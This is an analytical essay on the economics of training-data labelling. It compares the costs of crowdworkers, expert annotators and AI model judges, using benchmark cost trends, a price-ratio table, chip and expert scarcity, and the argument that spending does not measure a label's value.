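PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. Dagens PS cites a report by the broadcaster Yle about a company that advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling data in Swedish, while workers elsewhere described pay as low as €3.

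The developer pays more than the expert receives. If Mercor keeps a third of its revenue, an expert who earns $111 an hour costs the developer about $166. Zhu and Kang's $100 would then buy about 36 minutes of the expert's time, which is plausible for writing a short technical problem but generous for a quick comparison.

Better models can make expert work more expensive even at the same hourly rate. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and has seen the latest ChatGPT solve one in half an hour. A problem the model can already solve does little to reveal its weaknesses. If the developer pays for Grechuk's time either way, the time he spends on solved problems adds to the cost of each usable one.

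### The price of reaching a benchmark score

The price per token is an incomplete measure of AI costs because newer models may use more tokens to answer the same question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At each date, it uses the cost per question of the cheapest model that could reach the score. This cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

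In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that zero on this scale is the score expected from guessing, so 75 per cent means that the model answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly.

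The cost per question is roughly

price per token × tokens per question,

so it already includes any change in the length of the reasoning. A 13-fold fall could mean that tokens became 13 times cheaper and answers stayed the same length. It could also mean that tokens became 39 times cheaper and answers three times longer. A developer who takes the 13-fold fall and then adds a charge for longer reasoning would count the extra tokens twice.

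Roodman and Bye found that costs fall by 66 per cent a quarter when models first reach a given score, but by 32 per cent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. Developers may also train models for well-known benchmarks, which would exaggerate the fall in the cost of useful work. None of Roodman and Bye's benchmarks tests how well a model judges other models' answers, so the cost of a judge with a given accuracy could be falling faster or more slowly than 13-fold.

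The best available judge is not necessarily getting cheaper either. On a set of tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task and its predecessor $3.14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the firm's index, compared with 59 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost $0.58 per task, and 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $0.05. Frontier training costs have also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

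### Three ways the price ratio can move

The ratio of the human price to the model price changes according to

new ratio = old ratio × h / m,

where h is the factor by which the human price changes and m the factor by which the model price changes. The ratio widens when h is greater than m and narrows when h is smaller.

Suppose a crowdworker's label costs $0.67 and a frontier judge writes 2,400 tokens in each order, which costs about $0.19 at the prices used earlier. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps the same quality of judge for a year, always uses the newest frontier model, or uses the judge to replace experts instead of crowdworkers. The expert is assumed to take 20 minutes at $166 an hour, including the vendor's share.

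| Situation | Human label | Model label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.67 | $0.19 | 3.5 |
| Same judge quality a year later, 13-fold fall | $0.67 | $0.015 | 45 |
| Same judge quality a year later, 4.7-fold fall | $0.67 | $0.04 | 16 |
| Newer frontier judge, 18 per cent dearer | $0.67 | $0.23 | 3.0 |
| Frontier judge with 10,400 tokens in each order | $0.67 | $0.83 | 0.8 |
| Expert, starting judge | $55 | $0.19 | 290 |
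| Expert, judge with 10,400 tokens in each order | $55 | $0.83 | 66 |

A developer who is satisfied with today's judge gains the most from falling prices. Wages hardly affect the result, since a 10 per cent rise in the human price would only move the ratio of human to judge costs from 45 to 50. The savings soon become small in dollars. For 100,000 labels, the cost of running the judge would fall from $19,200 to about $1,500 in the first year and about $110 in the second, while the human labels would cost $67,000 throughout. By the second year, testing the judge would probably cost more than running it.

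The ratio may hardly change with the newest frontier model. The 18 per cent increase in the table is the difference in cost per task between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's list price for output was a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's, which would more than reverse the increase if it used no more tokens. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. But a developer who spends the savings on longer reasoning may end up with a judge that costs more than a crowdworker. The extra tokens count here because this calculation starts from the price per token, not from the cost of a fixed score.

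In this example, an expert label costs about 80 times as much as a crowdworker label. The ratio of human to model price grows by the same factor if the same judge can do the expert's work, but it can shrink if the work needs a better judge. A cheap model priced at $0.50 per million output tokens, writing 2,400 tokens in each order, can replace a $0.67 crowdworker label at about 1/280 of the price. The longer-reasoning frontier judge costs 1/66 as much as the expert it replaces, a smaller ratio, but it saves $54 per label instead of 67 cents. Both comparisons assume that the judge is accurate enough.

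### When chips and experts are scarce

Rental prices understate the cost of judging if the developer could have used the same chips for something more valuable. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, but demand can grow even faster. Paid token use on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models, rose 25-fold in a year, according to Tom's Hardware.

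Most of Anthropic's roughly $450 billion in cloud agreements can't be cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Once a developer has committed to paying for chips, running a judge model on idle ones costs almost nothing extra, but if those chips could serve paying customers, the developer gives up those sales. When a company uses its own model as a judge, the model's list price is a reasonable measure of the lost sales, so adding a separate charge for scarcity would count them twice.

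Spare capacity can determine whether long deliberation by a frontier judge is worthwhile. Suppose running the model costs its developer a fifth of the list price. A label that costs $0.83 at list price would then cost the developer $0.17 when it has spare capacity, a quarter of the price of the crowdworker's label. If the developer could sell every token, the label would cost it the full $0.83, more than the crowdworker's.

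The cost is harder to estimate when the chips would otherwise train new models. Anthropic reportedly uses about three quarters of its compute for research and training, which suggests it expects this work to be worth at least as much as extra sales. A long judging job could therefore cost more than the list price implies. For a cheap judge with short verdicts, even a tenfold increase would matter little, since the judging in the Constitutional AI example would still cost at most $3,580, far less than the human labels.

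Experts are scarce too. Foody told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, though he has an interest in portraying demand as strong. Lambert also says that data vendors are short of workers and favour customers with large budgets and well-known names. A smaller developer may therefore be unable to get expert labels in time, whatever it is willing to pay.

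### Why spending doesn't measure the value of labels

If a shortage of experts doubles their fees and developers buy the same number of labels, spending doubles but the labels are no more useful. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). This spending is good evidence that the developers expect the data to help, but not that the data has helped.

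Developers commit to these contracts before they know how well the data will work. Lambert thinks they probably spend millions of dollars on datasets that never contribute to a final model, and that few organisations have the staff and expertise to make full use of human data. Comparing results at equal budgets, as Banerjee and colleagues do, is a better test of whether labels are worth their price.

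Spending also gives a distorted picture of how much each source contributes. Suppose a developer buys a million labels from a cheap model judge for $2,400 and 10,000 labels from human experts for $550,000. The experts account for more than 99 per cent of the spending but only 1 per cent of the labels. Their labels might be essential because they cover the cases that the judge gets wrong, or they might add almost nothing. If the judge became 13 times cheaper, the experts' share of spending would rise further even if they supplied no more labels.
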